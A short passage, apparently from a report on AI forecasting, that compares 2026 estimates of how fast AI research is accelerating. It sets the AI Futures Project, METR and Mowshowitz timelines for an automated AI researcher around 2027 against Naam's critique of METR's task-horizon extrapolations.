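Forecasters disagreed even more sharply by November. Early in the year, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had put the pace of events at about 65% of that in *AI 2027*. METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Based on this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected an AI researcher better than any human team to arrive in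 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may arise because METR bases task lengths on the times of people new to the code, who can be much slower than its maintainers. If OpenAI's and Google's figures reflect how long their own staff would take, this difference could explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it.
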